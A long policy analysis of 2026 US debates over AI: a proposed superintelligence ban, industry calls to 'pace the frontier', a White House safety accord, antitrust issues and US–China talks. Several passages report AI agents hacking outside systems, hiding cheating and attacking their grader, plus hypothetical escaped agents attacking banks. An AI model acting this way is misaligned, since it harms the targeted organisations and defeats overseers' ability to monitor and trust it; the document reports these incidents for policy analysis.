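*The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's September summary of their bill, describes a ban on developing or deploying superintelligence, which it defines in two ways. One is an AI system that shows, or that someone could easily modify to show, abilities that "match or exceed" those of people in "a broad range" of mental work. The other is a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

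A system that matches people at a broad range of tasks is closer to AGI than to what most people mean by superintelligence. OpenAI released its Astra model on the day of the announcement, and its president, Greg Brockman, said the model could be powerful enough to qualify as AGI, Axios reported. If it did qualify, the summary's definition covered a product that customers were already using, and the new agency would have had to supervise its destruction.

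Whether a model meets the first definition depends largely on which humans it has to match. Most leading models of 2026 would probably meet it if the standard were an ordinary adult, since they write software, translate and answer exam questions better than most people. Far fewer would if the standard were the best specialist in each field. The phrase "a broad range" could mean ten tasks or a thousand. The second definition is no easier to apply, because a model that can break into government networks might count as undermining the government. Companies could not rely on safeguards to take a model outside either definition if those safeguards were easy to remove.

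Sanders and Casar seem to have noticed the problem, since matching people is no longer enough for a system to be covered by the bill they introduced. As Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*, the system must beat human performance in most domains or tasks, or be able to plan and carry out humanity's destruction or disempowerment. Hawley and Blumenthal had defined superintelligence in 2025 as something for the Energy Department to watch for. Their definition required all three of these traits: long autonomous operation, performance at or above the human level in most domains, and a potential to modify itself in ways that could escape human control. The table applies the definitions to four imaginary models.

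| Imaginary model | Hawley–Blumenthal, 2025 | Sanders–Casar summary, 3 September | Sanders–Casar bill, 23 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equals people at most tasks, works only when prompted | No | Yes | No |
| Beats people at most tasks, works only when prompted | No | Yes | Yes |
| Beats people at most tasks, works alone for weeks, can rewrite itself to escape oversight | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Poor at most tasks, but could bring down the US government by cyberattack | No | Yes | Only if that would disempower humanity |

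The bill might still cover existing models under another clause. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that Casar highlighted a ban on systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the capacity to help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, to deceive people or to modify their own functions. OpenAI's agents had already tried to hide their cheating during the July attack. If that counts as a capacity to deceive, the precursor clause would be stricter than the definition of superintelligence that Sanders and Casar had just narrowed.

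Precise wording matters more here than in most regulation because the penalties are severe. People who broke the ban or the pause could go to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compared to the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk describes as legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business. The Supreme Court has struck down criminal provisions that did not give people fair notice of what was forbidden, including part of a federal sentencing law in 2015. An engineer about to start a training run cannot know whether the finished model will outperform people at most tasks. The limit on computing power, which the sponsors attached to the pause, is much easier to obey.

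#### The pause

Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would immediately pause development of advanced AI, which the sponsors define as systems trained with 10^25 operations or more, Stan reports. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used about twice that many operations to train GPT-4, so the bill's computing limit is lower than the one the 2023 letter implied. Anthropic had recommended the same threshold, but for oversight, not a halt.

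The pause would end when a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had issued clear rules. After that, a company would need a charter from the department to build or sell advanced AI. It would have to submit its plans before development and get final approval before public release. This is the only measure members of Congress proposed in this period that would directly halt training.

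The condition for ending the pause addresses Sam Altman's objection to a fixed pause better than the 2023 letter did, but it gives the president a great deal of control over the length. A president could prolong the pause by leaving posts empty, or shorten it by hiring quickly and approving weak rules. Even a willing administration might need years to meet the condition. The Commerce Department proposed a far simpler rule, on reporting, in September 2024 and had not finished it when Biden left office four months later.

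#### Would the United States wait for other countries?

The bill's ban and pause would bind American developers from the start, regardless of what China does. A separate clause would make it US international policy to pursue agreements, coordination with allies and measures such as export controls to prevent superintelligence "anywhere in the world". The new department would work with the State Department on this. Congress can declare such a policy but cannot make a reluctant president negotiate seriously, so the international provisions might not take effect as reliably as the domestic ones.

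Casar acknowledged that people in the technology industry and elsewhere opposed a compulsory domestic pause without an international agreement, Roll Call reported. He answered that no other industry relies on voluntary commitments based on companies' own tolerance for risk. This is a good argument for making a limit compulsory, but it doesn't address the critics' objection to imposing one before an international agreement.

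Both sponsors cited the Cold War as a precedent. Casar wanted to pursue international agreements as the United States had done then, according to Grabien's *Dem Rep. Casar*. Sanders told Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, that Ronald Reagan had been smart enough to sit down with Mikhail Gorbachev and work out a nuclear treaty. But the United States began deploying new missiles in Western Europe in 1983, while it was negotiating, and gave them up only under a 1987 agreement that required both countries to destroy that whole class of weapon, with inspectors on both sides. Reagan's example therefore supports a conditional pause better than it supports this bill.

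A better precedent for going first is Richard Nixon's decision in 1969 to end the American biological weapons programme, three years before states signed the convention banning such weapons. His decision made the treaty easier to reach, and the United States gave up little because officials doubted that the weapons were useful. The Soviet Union also signed, then secretly expanded its own programme, with no inspectors to detect it. People who believe that superintelligence would escape anyone's control can likewise conclude that giving it up sacrifices nothing worth having, while those who expect it to be controllable and decisive in war will give more weight to the Soviet cheating.

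ITIF takes the second view. In its statement on the bill (ITIF, 2026), Daniel Castro argued that China "will not stop" because the United States does, so the ban would give it a strategic advantage "while doing nothing to eliminate the underlying risks". This is the most serious objection to the bill, and it applies even if Sanders is right about the danger, because a catastrophe that began in a Chinese laboratory would reach Americans too. The objection is stronger against a permanent unilateral ban than it would have been against a six-month pause, since any lead runs out eventually. Sanders and Casar could slow China through export controls, and might persuade its leaders that the offer of a treaty was sincere, but neither would be a Chinese ban.

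Castro's other arguments are weaker. He called many of the worst risks speculative and wanted safety work to proceed alongside development. The catastrophes are speculative, but OpenAI did lose control of its agents in July, while safety work and development were proceeding together. He was right, though, that a ban would delay medical and scientific benefits. Casar stressed that the pause would not cover all AI and that he hoped for medical breakthroughs, but the models above the threshold are probably the most likely to produce them.

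Some AI safety advocates also withheld support from the bill. The Alliance for Secure AI, which had backed the Lieu–Moran kill switch, credited Sanders and Casar with taking superintelligence seriously but preferred "a more measured approach". The day before the September announcement, its chief executive, Brendan Steinhauser, had called for an enforceable, verifiable deal between Trump and Xi. Several AI company employees did endorse the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI.

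Cappelletti reported that the bill faced "long odds" in the Republican-controlled Congress. It had no number on the day its sponsors introduced it.

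## September 2026: AI company leaders ask for a slowdown and the government responds

On 12 September 2026, nine days after Sanders and Casar announced their ban, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which the ban would bind, published an essay proposing that AI companies, and eventually governments, limit how fast AI improves. President Trump rejected the idea the next day. By the end of the month, Amodei and five other industry leaders had signed a voluntary safety accord with Trump.

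### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) expressed enthusiasm for AI, which he thought could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. He mentioned that his father had died of a disease that became curable a few years later. But two developments had convinced him that companies were moving too fast. The first was that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about that summer, mainly because companies were using it to build the next generation of AI. The second was the July attack on Hugging Face, in which OpenAI's agents went after targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the system that graded them.

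The attack did little damage, but Amodei feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm that behaved no better could take over the internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Because the misbehaviour had already happened, his forecast depends on how quickly such agents become more capable. He also refused to treat the attack as one company's failure. Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models entered other organisations' systems without permission during tests, and Meta had disclosed an incident of its own, as Mascellino (2026) noted in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*.

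Some Anthropic staff were more alarmed than Amodei. Days before the essay, a researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned and said that AI developers sincerely think it might kill everyone before the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment work at Anthropic, agreed and put the chance above 10% within ten years, according to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026).

Amodei used "pacing" to mean that training would continue, but companies would take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He did not ask for a pause. He proposed three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order.

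Anthropic immediately promised a team of outside evaluators, from a body such as METR, the same kind of access that employees have. The evaluators would check whether the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess its training process as well as its finished models. Amodei asked governments to require this of every frontier company. He compared the arrangement to the way regulators sometimes place supervisors inside banks.

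Next, frontier companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. Such agreements between competitors may break competition law, so he asked Washington for an antitrust waiver (Stanciuc, 2026, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*). Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments "to the extent this is possible", while taking seriously how hard it would be to verify compliance.

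Amodei, who had not signed the 2023 pause letter, said a pause would have made little sense then because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from them about the risks. It would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thought researchers could learn a lot from current models about what goes wrong, and that an extra year or two of work on them could greatly reduce the danger. This answers the question Palantir's Shyam Sankar had put to senators in 2023, about what would be different when a six-month pause ended. But Amodei's account omits that governments could have used a pause in 2023 to train inspectors and work out how to verify a limit. Three years later, they still had few inspectors and few ways to verify one.

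#### How much time could democracies gain without China?

Amodei thought coordinated pacing could gain time without giving up the American lead. A simple calculation gives a rough estimate of how long that lead would last if China took no part. Suppose American laboratories are *L* months ahead and pacing cuts their progress to a fraction *r* of its normal speed, while Chinese laboratories advance as before. The lead shrinks by 1 − *r* months every month, so it lasts *L* ÷ (1 − *r*) months.

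Scher and colleagues estimated that American laboratories had a six-month lead over China. If the laboratories worked at half speed, they would lose that lead after one year, and at three-quarters speed they would lose it after two. In both cases they would have delayed their own progress by six months, because they can delay only by the length of their lead before China catches up. Pacing among democracies could therefore not provide "an extra year or two" unless the lead was longer than most estimates or Chinese progress also slowed.

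Chinese AI progress might slow somewhat, since Chinese laboratories learn from American models and would have less to copy. Tighter export controls could also help. But on these figures, a delay as long as Amodei wanted would probably need China's agreement, the step he was least sure of.

Amodei also believed that a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the United States and the world. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) accepted that America cannot stop while China continues, but thought Amodei had asserted the danger more than demonstrated it. Bauschard asked which capabilities a country has to lead in, by how much and for how long, and why a slightly better model should count for more than factories, energy or alliances. He also asked why anyone should assume that the United States would still control an AI powerful enough to make those things irrelevant. Amodei's plan partly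 answers that last question, because he wanted the extra time to learn how to control such systems. The plan does not settle how China would react to an overwhelming American advantage, and a government that feared one would have good reason to refuse inspectors.

### Who backed him, and on what terms

Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed the same day. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) quotes a post in which he said that OpenAI had been discussing for weeks the need to pace the frontier and would also give independent evaluators employee-like access. Garekar reported that Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed too, and that Satya Nadella of Microsoft indicated that he did. Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI build most of the American frontier models, so the request came from the companies the administration was relying on to beat China.

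The company leaders supported a slowdown in general terms, but nobody announced a limit on training or a date by which rivals would agree on one. Altman's reply committed OpenAI to the evaluators, the part of the proposal that would slow a company down least, because a laboratory can host a team from METR and still train its next model on schedule.

The most prominent dissenter was Jensen Huang, the chief executive of Nvidia, who had dismissed the risks as overblown. Nvidia sells the chips that companies use to train frontier models, so a slowdown would probably reduce its sales.

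### Trump's refusal

Trump had already dismissed fears of human extinction on 10 September. On 13 September, reporters in Doonbeg, Ireland, asked him about the proposed slowdown. He said that the United States was leading China and that he wanted to keep it that way, because "whoever wins with AI wins". He said "we can put guardrails", but blamed "negative forces" for raising things that would not happen.

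He was harsher the next day. In a live phone call to Huang, who was speaking at a conference in Los Angeles, he called the warnings "a hoax" and said robots would not take over the world. On social media he asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy". He also wrote that the only safeguard the country needed was a "strong and smart (high IQ) president".

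Like most officials since 2023, Trump responded to the proposal as if the United States would be slowing down alone. His remark about winning was the familiar race argument, which has some force against pacing that covers only American companies. Based on the calculation above, a long slowdown of that kind would probably use up the American lead. But Amodei had also asked the government to negotiate with China, and he wanted to preserve the lead in the meantime.

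The "hoax" remark is harder to defend. Amodei had specifically warned about agents that hack computers, as OpenAI's agents had done in July, not about robots. The administration had also restricted two Anthropic models in June over cybersecurity fears. An official could consistently believe that hacking is a real danger and that extinction is a fantasy, but would still need to answer the botnet forecast, and Trump did not.

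The June episode, when the government acted within days of a release, also gave some support to his confidence in a strong president. However, export rules would give a president little power over a model still in training, or over agents that escape from a laboratory before anyone outside it knows they exist.

### Sacks's objections

David Sacks, the investor who had been Trump's AI adviser, made a more careful case on X on 13 September. He said Amodei's proposal looked like "regulatory capture", meaning that established companies would use the rules to hold back newer rivals. This does not fit well with Trump's complaint that regulation would bankrupt the industry's leaders, since the same rule could hardly both entrench and bankrupt them.

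Whether the charge of regulatory capture is fair depends on how a limit would work. Suppose one company's best model scores 100 on some measure of capability and a rival's scores 80. If both must stop at 100, the rival can catch up. If both may improve by only 10 points a year, the rival stays 20 points behind for as long as the rule lasts. Amodei's proposed limits on the rate of progress are closer to the second rule, so Sacks had a point. His criticism was weaker for embedded evaluators, whose cost would be trivial for any company that can afford to train a frontier model.

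Others shared his suspicion of Amodei's motives. Trent wrote that "frontier" was a word that "functions like a moat". Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, pointed out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026) that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow, had just made a profit two quarters in a row and was preparing to go public. He added in a newsletter post, *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), that Amodei was very concerned about the danger, but not enough to delay the share sale.

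Karpf reached the opposite conclusion from Sacks, arguing that the government has to restrain companies because their moral concerns and financial interests cannot line up. He objected to Amodei's comparison with banking because bank supervisors are effective only when backed by serious government penalties. METR could report that Anthropic had broken a promise, but it could not fine the company. Amodei had asked governments to make the evaluators compulsory, which would help if the law also set penalties.

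Sacks then argued that companies did not need "anyone else's permission" to be responsible, and that they should slow down themselves if their unreleased models were so frightening. He was right that nothing prevented Anthropic from delaying a model, and right to be sceptical of a company that calls for a slowdown while speeding up. But a company that slows down alone may hand the lead to a less careful one, which was why Amodei wanted the others to join. Administration officials use the same reasoning about China when they say the United States must never slow down unilaterally, yet Sacks was asking Anthropic to slow down alone.

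He also said that the companies' motives were not purely altruistic, because they faced "massive product-liability exposure" if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. This is probably true, and it supports using liability to make companies careful. It does not show that a slowdown is a bad idea, since people often have selfish reasons for sensible precautions. But liability works best when the company can pay. Few companies could cover damage of hundreds of billions of dollars, the figure in Amodei's forecast, and a lawsuit comes only after the harm.

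### The antitrust dispute

The companies might well need permission in one respect, antitrust law. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids competitors to make agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement to hold back a product is an obvious candidate. In 1969 the Justice Department sued the big American carmakers for conspiring to delay pollution controls, and they settled. Good intentions are not a reliable defence. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that it had to ban competitive bidding because price competition would endanger the public. Customers who win an antitrust case can collect three times their losses.

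*Enabling Frontier Lab Coordination to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025), published before Amodei's essay, described concern within AI companies that working with competitors on safety could bring scrutiny from regulators. Anthropic had by then asked regulators what kinds of safety coordination were permissible. OpenAI had promised in its 2018 charter to "stop competing with and start assisting" a safety-conscious rival that came close to building AGI first, which raises the same problem.

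In *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, Hanley and Rao (2026) called the industry's request for an exemption a ruse. They thought the companies could hold safety talks under a suitable structure until Washington had better leadership. Anthropic's earlier request for guidance is some evidence that its worry was sincere, though a sincere company can still benefit from an exemption. An overly broad exemption could let a few firms discuss prices, customers or release dates in the name of safety.

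On 18 September, six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, Musk's AI company. They alleged that the leaders' public support for a slowdown amounted to an illegal agreement among competitors (Associated Press, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*, 2026). Amodei wanted a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said that safety work need not wait for one.

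The subscribers' case was difficult because courts usually require evidence of an actual agreement, and several executives praising the same essay may have acted independently. The subscribers would also need to show that they had lost something, and no company had yet announced a limit on training. Even so, the suit weakened Sacks's claim that the companies needed no permission, because if public statements alone could lead to a lawsuit, lawyers would be very nervous about a signed agreement to limit training.

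In November the US Chamber of Commerce, the country's largest business lobby, published experts' answers on the question in *AI & Antitrust* (2026). Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators. That may be enough for some kinds of cooperation, but probably not for all of them:

| What competitors do together | Antitrust risk | What would probably settle it |
|---|---|---|
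| Share incident reports and testing methods | Low | Guidance from regulators |
| Adopt a common standard, such as embedded evaluators | Moderate, if it shuts out smaller firms | Guidance, and a process open to newcomers |
| Agree not to train beyond a set level or rate | High | An exemption, or a law that imposes the limit |

Guidance indicates when federal regulators are likely to sue, but it does not bind courts, state attorneys general or private plaintiffs such as the subscribers. A company that relied on it to join an agreement to limit training would therefore still be taking a considerable risk.

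Trump could perhaps also have used the Defense Production Act for safety talks, without going to Congress. The Act, which Biden had used to make developers report their training runs, lets the executive branch approve voluntary agreements between companies for national defence. Companies that keep to the approved terms have a defence against antitrust claims. Federal officials used this power in 2020 to coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic, but an agreement to slow an industry down would be very different.

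Congress could also impose a limit directly. This would largely remove the antitrust problem, because companies that obey a law are not conspiring, and it would bind companies that refused to join a voluntary agreement. The antitrust dispute therefore matters much less to supporters of a national law or a treaty than to those who hope the laboratories will agree to slow down.

### Congress and the letter to Trump

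Amodei published his essay about seven weeks before the midterm elections, when the public was turning against AI and data centres. Garekar reported that congressional leaders said something should be done but had no firm plans. Members of the Senate Commerce Committee held talks about legislation, and Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal demanded a vote. Neither effort had produced a law by the end of September. Even Hawley and Blumenthal's 2025 bill would not have let the government stop a training run.

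Maria Cantwell of Washington, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, and 16 other senators wrote to Trump on 23 September, the day Sanders and Casar introduced their bill and the eve of his summit with Xi Jinping. They asked him to negotiate a formal agreement with China on guardrails and global standards for developing, testing and using frontier models, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cantwell & Colleagues Push Trump To Negotiate AI Guardrails With Xi Jinping* (2026).

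The senators wanted the two governments to discuss four subjects in particular:

- standards for how companies develop and test models;
- oversight and monitoring of those models;
- human control over the use of autonomous systems;
- "technological verification" of whatever the two sides agreed.

They argued that safety incidents had shown that testing and releasing AI models without regulation threatens national and international infrastructure. They also argued that protecting American leadership would require international cooperation, starting with China.

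The letter did not mention a pause or a ceiling on computing power. Negotiators could have met its requests with common tests that did not delay any new models. But a standard for development, unlike one for release, could in principle include a limit on training. The request for verification is more important. In 2023 senators had heard that a verifiable agreement was "close to impossible", and none of them had proposed work on verification for a joint pause. Now 17 senators wanted the president to include verification in negotiations.

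The letter also avoided the main objection to the Sanders–Casar bill. American companies would have accepted new obligations only as part of a deal that also bound their Chinese rivals. If Daniel Castro was right that China "will not stop," the two countries might not have reached a deal, but American companies would not have been bound alone. However, the letter had no legal force, and 17 senators are far short of the 67 votes that a treaty might need. Trump could raise the subject with Xi, as the senators asked, without adopting any of their aims.

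### The White House Accord

Trump had planned since mid-September to summon the heads of the AI companies. On 29 September he and six company leaders signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The six were Amodei for Anthropic, Sundar Pichai for Google, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI and Huang for Nvidia. Altman was giving a keynote at an OpenAI event that day. Microsoft and Amazon, which had joined Biden's voluntary commitments in 2023, did not sign.

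The accord's title is misleading to anyone who has followed the debate about superintelligence. On the same day, Trump signed an executive order telling federal agencies to say "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", and he asked Congress to write the new term into law. The accord therefore covers frontier AI in general. If the usage spreads, some voters could mistake a bill to ban superintelligence for a bill to ban all AI.

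Under the one-page text, companies that train and deploy frontier models should set up what the signatories called four layers of controls, as Mascellino explains. Each company would monitor its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, with attention to cybersecurity, biological and chemical risks, and would ensure that the models do not hack into systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check that these controls worked, and so would an independent outside auditor or evaluator. An independent committee of the company's board would receive reports from all of these people and make sure that the company fixed the problems they found.

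The companies also agreed to meet regularly to establish safety standards and best practices. They accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into laws or regulations, and committed to the measures in the meantime.

The accord goes beyond the 2023 White House commitments in two ways. The companies had mainly promised the Biden administration that they would test models before release, whereas this accord also calls for monitoring during training. Boards would also have to be told about failures, and directors will find an auditor's written warning harder to ignore. That could matter, because *The New York Times* reported on the day of the signing that OpenAI executives had brushed aside internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems, as Basu (2026) noted in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*.

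The accord does not limit AI development. It sets no ceiling on computing power, no capability level at which training must stop and no test that a model has to pass. A company could satisfy all four layers and still begin a larger training run. Monitoring might lead a board to delay a model, but that would be the board's choice, which companies could already make. The promise that models will not hack comes closest to a firm standard, and the accord attaches no consequence to breaking it.

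The accord also fell well short of the proposals in Amodei's essay. An outside auditor could examine a company's controls periodically, whereas Amodei had wanted evaluators to work inside the company continuously and help judge the alignment of its training methods. The accord did not limit the rate of progress, include an antitrust waiver or involve China. The regular meetings might add to the companies' legal worries, since a president's invitation does not exempt competitors from the Sherman Act.

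Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution, but it created no new legal requirements. He had told reporters that AI companies should police themselves, and praised their "tremendous self-policing". The Federal Trade Commission could perhaps treat a broken commitment as deception, as with the 2023 commitments, but no agency was responsible for checking whether companies complied. The White House did not set deadlines for parts of the accord until December.

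The signatories disagreed about what the accord meant. Amodei told reporters that it was only "a start". Sacks credited Trump's leadership for the companies "accepting responsibility" for safety, which he had told them to do two weeks earlier. The accord's line about future laws allowed for Amodei's reading, but only Congress could pass such laws.

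## Talks with China on AI, May to November 2026

Trump met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026, in Washington in September and in Shenzhen in November, and discussed AI with him each time. The senators who wrote to Trump before the Washington meeting wanted formal guardrails and a way to verify them. By late November the two governments had agreed on a dialogue, a channel for reporting incidents and, according to Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, a rule that humans must take part in major military decisions. During the same months, Trump ruled out slowing AI down and said he would rather not cooperate with China while the United States was ahead. His administration also tightened its controls on chips.

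The two governments' written accounts of the meetings do not always match. A result that both governments published is more reliable than one that a single official mentioned on television.

### Beijing, 14–15 May

On 10 May American officials told reporters that they wanted to "open up a conversation" with China and see whether the two countries needed a communication channel on AI, according to Axios' *Trump's China trip revives debate on global AI guardrails* (2026). Hacking was the immediate worry. The Carnegie Endowment noted that week that models such as Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 had found security flaws that experts had missed for decades, and that Chinese models would probably soon be as capable. Bessent had warned that attackers could use AI for large-scale attacks on American banks. The Carnegie analysis supported talks because a model can cause catastrophic harm anywhere, whichever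 country built it, but it also called scepticism about the talks appropriate.

Relations between the two countries were strained. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) listed recent American moves against China, including sanctions on three Chinese firms accused of giving Iran satellite images. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, had also written a memo accusing Chinese entities of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal frontier AI.

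On the flight out of Beijing, Trump said that he and Xi had "talked about possibly working together for guardrails" on AI. When reporters asked what kind, he answered, "Standard guardrails that we talk about all the time," according to The Star's *Trump says he discussed AI guardrails, Nvidia’s chips with Xi* (2026). The two countries had no standard guardrails, except possibly the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons. The presidents signed nothing on AI, as The Next Web's *Trump leaves Beijing saying he and Xi talked AI guardrails* reported.

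Neither the American nor the Chinese government mentioned AI in its first account of the summit. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) of 17 May listed 200 Boeing aircraft, at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, and new boards for trade and investment. Wang Yi, China's foreign minister, had briefed the press at length on 15 May and named eight areas in which the countries would have more exchanges, from military relations to tourism, but AI was not one of them (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Briefing by Foreign Minister Wang Yi on China-U.S. Summit and Common Understandings* (2026)).

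Semafor reported that Bessent told CNBC the United States and China would discuss how to keep powerful models away from "nonstate actors". He ranked the coming talks on "AI protocols" among the summit's three most important achievements, according to the newsletter aisafetychina (*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*). On 19 May Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman, confirmed in reply to a question that the presidents had agreed on a dialogue on AI between the two governments (Xinhua, *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI*, 2026).

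Officials on both sides confirmed the agreement, but it did not yet amount to much. The White House left it out of the fact sheet, which is odd given how highly the treasury secretary ranked it. The fact sheet may have been the wrong place for it, because its headline was about results for workers, farmers and industry. Officials may also not have settled enough to publish.

The two governments seem to have wanted different things from the talks. Bessent doubted that there would be any discussions if China were leading in AI, and said the United States would put "U.S. best practices, U.S. values" into AI and take them to the world (Lawder, in *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). This is close to the Action Plan's programme of exporting American standards. Guo described the two countries as leading AI powers that needed to work together on both development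 and governance. A Council on Foreign Relations comparison of the two governments' accounts of the whole summit called the result "a mutually useful ambiguity", and the description fits AI well.

Reactions in the United States did not follow party lines. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump and Xi Didn't Settle in Beijing, With Nicholas Burns*, Burns, ambassador to China under Biden, thought talks made sense and compared them to those between Washington and Moscow after the Cuban Missile Crisis. The America First Policy Institute, which supports Trump, was more enthusiastic. Salvador (2026) wrote in the institute's *President Trump's AI Leadership is winning support* that Trump had taken major steps toward agreements on guardrails, and suggested that he might deserve the Nobel Peace Prize. Semafor reported that others believed a dialogue could backfire. They had some reason to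 worry, since Chinese negotiators might use the talks to press for relief from chip controls, or learn from American questions which capabilities frighten American officials most.

### Washington, 23–25 September

Before Xi came to Washington, OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face and the heads of the leading AI companies had asked for a slowdown. At talks with Chinese officials the weekend before the visit, Bessent focused on a channel for AI emergencies, and the American side proposed an alert system for incidents that threaten national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026).

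The presidents met at the White House on 24 September. In Xinhua's Chinese account, Xi said the two countries compete in AI but have even more reason to cooperate, and that each should use its strengths instead of guarding against the other. He was probably thinking of export controls. He wanted to continue the dialogue, prevent misuse together and keep humans in control of the technology. According to Xinhua, Trump said that AI concerned the future of humanity, and that the two countries should keep talking about it and cooperate more.

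Trump's public remarks that week were nearly the opposite. He called for leaving AI "exactly where it is", a position that *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* (Gold, 2026) contrasted with Xi's. As he left the White House on 26 September, he said the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes" and compared the fear of AI to global warming and other supposed hoaxes. Asked about working with China, he said, "I would rather not integrate, because we're leading by a lot," and added that a leader does not "open it up". He also said that he and Xi had not spent much time on AI, according to an Al Jazeera report that ChinaTechNews ran as *Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts* (2026). He had not changed his mind by early October, judging by The Star's *Trump rejects calls to work with China on AI safety* (2026).

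Both versions could be accurate, because a host may well speak warmly of cooperation in private. But Xinhua's editors choose which remarks to report, and this remark suited them. The items that both governments put in writing are better evidence of what Trump agreed to.

The White House announced two items on AI in a fact sheet released late on 25 September. One was a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" in which the United States and China would discuss the technology's dangers and advantages, and the other was a channel for "SI incidents". Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quoted the passage, which set the next exchange for no later than November. Xinhua's list of eight outcomes from the visit, published the next day, included both items as its seventh point and also gave November as the date of the next session.

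Xinhua wrote "AI" throughout and did not list any agreement on terminology, although the White House had announced that the two sides agreed to say "super intelligence" from then on. Trump posted that Xi "seemed to like" the name, according to ChinaTechNews' *Trump hails ‘very productive’ talks with China’s Xi* (2026). On 26 September, a foreign ministry spokesperson told the state broadcaster CCTV that China took the American position seriously and respected the American wording, but kept using the term "AI", suggesting that China did not intend to adopt the new term.

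Trump's "SI" covers every kind of AI, while the Chinese term for super intelligence usually means AI beyond human ability, as the English term did until September. The difference has had no practical effect so far, because neither government has promised anything that depends on a definition. It would matter in a treaty limiting "SI", which the United States could read as covering existing commercial models and China as covering only AI that does not yet exist.

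#### What would count as an incident?

Neither government explained in detail what the channel was for. Stan pointed out that the White House had not defined "incident", and Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it was also unclear what each side would have to tell the other.

An incident channel between the two governments could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. Suppose that AI agents under test at a Chinese laboratory escape and start breaking into American banks. American analysts would trace the attack to machines in China and might well take it for an act of the Chinese state. Beijing could use the channel to say quickly that the agents were out of control and to send technical details that helped the banks stop them. But a government that had ordered the attack would send the same message, so American officials would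 want evidence, such as logs from the laboratory. A channel that worked well would therefore push the two governments toward checking each other's claims, which a joint pause would also require.

The 1986 convention on nuclear accidents is a useful model. Governments agreed on it after the Soviet Union kept quiet for two days about the Chernobyl accident. It obliges a country to notify others immediately if an accident may spread radiation across borders, and to supply data about the release. The United States and China have both joined it. The September agreement, by contrast, provides for a telephone line but includes no published duty to answer it. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart, although the two ministries had had a direct line for years.

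The US government also cannot tell China about AI incidents it does not know about. OpenAI took nearly two weeks to notice what its agents were doing in July. Trump had revoked the order requiring developers to give the government their test results, and under the September accord companies report problems to their own boards. The US government, like China's, might learn of the next escape from the victim.

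CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported that the summit produced no major breakthroughs, but that analysts valued the new working groups because they could keep disputes from escalating. According to Xinhua's list, the two militaries also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication soon. Kratsios wrote on X that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance" and rejected what he called "a globalist scheme of control" for AI.

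### Shenzhen, 19 November

The White House had said the next exchange under the dialogue would take place by November. On 11 November Treasury Secretary Bessent said at a dinner in New York that the United States would focus on superintelligence in its talks with China at the Asia-Pacific summit in Shenzhen. He hoped to build a channel for reporting risks and to exchange norms for testing large models, according to Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”事宜* (2026). The two governments had agreed on a channel almost seven weeks earlier, but Bessent still described it as something to build.

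His other aim was more ambitious than it sounds, because governments that want to stop AI development together must first agree on which test results are alarming.

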